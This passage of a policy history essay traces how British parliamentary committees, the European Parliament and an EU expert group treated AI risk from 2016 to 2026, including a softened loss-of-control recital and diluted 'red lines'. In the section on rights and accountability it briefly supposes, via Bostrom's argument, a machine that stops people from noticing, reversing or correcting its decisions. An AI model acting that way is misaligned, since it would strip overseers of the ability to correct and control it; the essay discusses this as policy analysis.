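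WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes ministers' June reply to the report as broadly supportive. The reply relied on three new bodies, an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to make Britain a leader in AI and to deal with the questions AI raised. These bodies came closer to a standing commission than anything the government had offered MPs, though none had the job of considering limits on AI's progress.

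When the Lords debated the report that November (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018), Clement-Jones praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity". Viscount Hanworth went further than the committee had, calling the main hazards of AI "both familiar and mundane" and comparing them to the trouble public bodies get into when they buy computer systems that no one on their staff understands.

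### The recital that the European Parliament shortened

The European Parliament came closer than either British committee to endorsing Bostrom's fear, but then drew back. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, presented a draft resolution on civil law rules for robotics. One of its recitals, the opening clauses that give the reasons for a text, warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people were not prepared, this could threaten their ability to control what they had made and perhaps the survival of the species.

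The Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The adopted recital mentioned only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. It no longer included the timeframe of a few decades or the warnings about loss of control and a threat to survival, so it gave no reason to worry about that possibility.

Most of the resolution was about who pays when a robot injures someone. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day be legally recognised as "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. This suggestion attracted nearly all the attention. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, arguing among other things that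 it would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

The Parliament also answered the question that Dowd had put to Nelson. It said that Asimov's laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. Yudkowsky would have agreed with that reason, but he concluded from it that the problem was unsolved and dangerous. The Parliament's answer is legally sound as long as engineers are able to carry out the duty it gives them.

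### A disagreement among 52 experts

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. They came from companies, universities and campaigning organisations. One was Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge risk centre and the Future of Life Institute. The group issued draft ethics guidelines in December and a final version in April 2019.

The draft had a section on critical concerns, including covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The members admitted that they had not agreed on how serious these were, and asked the public for comments. The final guidelines kept the long-term concerns in a short paragraph near the end, which recommended assessing them regularly because their possible impact was high and future developments were uncertain. According to a footnote, some members counted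 superintelligence and general AI among these concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic.

This was a small victory for people like Tallinn. The argument for regular assessment was the one Dietterich and Horvitz had made, that a little attention requires little effort, and it now appeared in a document that companies across Europe would read. But the experts did not say who should carry out the assessments or how often.

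Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, was angry about a related change. He and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", things that Europe should never do with AI. Their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. Industry representatives objected, and the red lines became "critical concerns". In an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger called the result "ethics washing". The guidelines were voluntary, so red lines would not have bound anyone, but later legislators would have found them harder to ignore.

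### What "human values" came to mean

All these bodies wanted AI to respect human values, but they meant something different from Russell, who was describing a property of the machine's own objective.

| Text | Values it emphasised | Who had to uphold them |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, 2016 | Transparency, absence of bias, privacy, accountability | Developers, with advice from a commission |
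| European Parliament, 2017 | Dignity, privacy, safety, compensation for harm | Designers, manufacturers and operators |
| House of Lords committee, 2018 | The common good, intelligibility, fairness, data rights, education, and no autonomous power to hurt or deceive people | Industry and existing regulators |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social well-being, accountability | Organisations that develop or use AI |

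Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide who gets a flat. The committees held that a rejected applicant should be able to find out why, an official should be able to reverse the decision, and the council should compensate her if it broke the law. None of this requires the system to have good values, and it could be a crude formula designed only to fill flats quickly.

This approach has an advantage over that of alignment researchers, who had trouble saying whose values a machine should follow. Legislators could start from rights that their countries had already argued over and agreed on. They could also act without waiting for a breakthrough in machine learning.

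Putting such values into law was still difficult. The Commons committee expected new European data protection rules, due to take effect in 2018, to give people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and two Oxford colleagues argued that the rules contained no such right, only a more limited right to be told in general terms how a system works. Even a full technical explanation of a deep neural network may not help an applicant understand the decision.

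Rights, transparency and accountability all assume that people stay in charge and can notice a wrong decision, reverse it and hold the responsible party liable. Bostrom's argument was about a machine that would prevent them from doing so. The committees had good answers to the problems of 2018, and those answers were enough if such a machine is impossible or very distant. Otherwise, the whole scheme depends on somebody solving the alignment problem first.

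The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions, among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, problems of control that arise when a model is not aligned with what people intend. Governments had used almost the same words in November 2023, at a summit Britain convened at Bletchley Park. The Lords committee had called for a global summit on AI five years before that, but it considered the technology's risks mundane and wanted the summit to agree on norms.

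### Westminster in 2026

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a debate on superintelligence, the subject that its committee had put aside in 2018.

In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by October 2026 Parliament had not passed such a law. Britain still left most oversight of AI to existing regulators, as the Lords committee had recommended. It had also set up a government institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute depends on companies to give it access voluntarily and has no legal power to stop a release because of what it finds.
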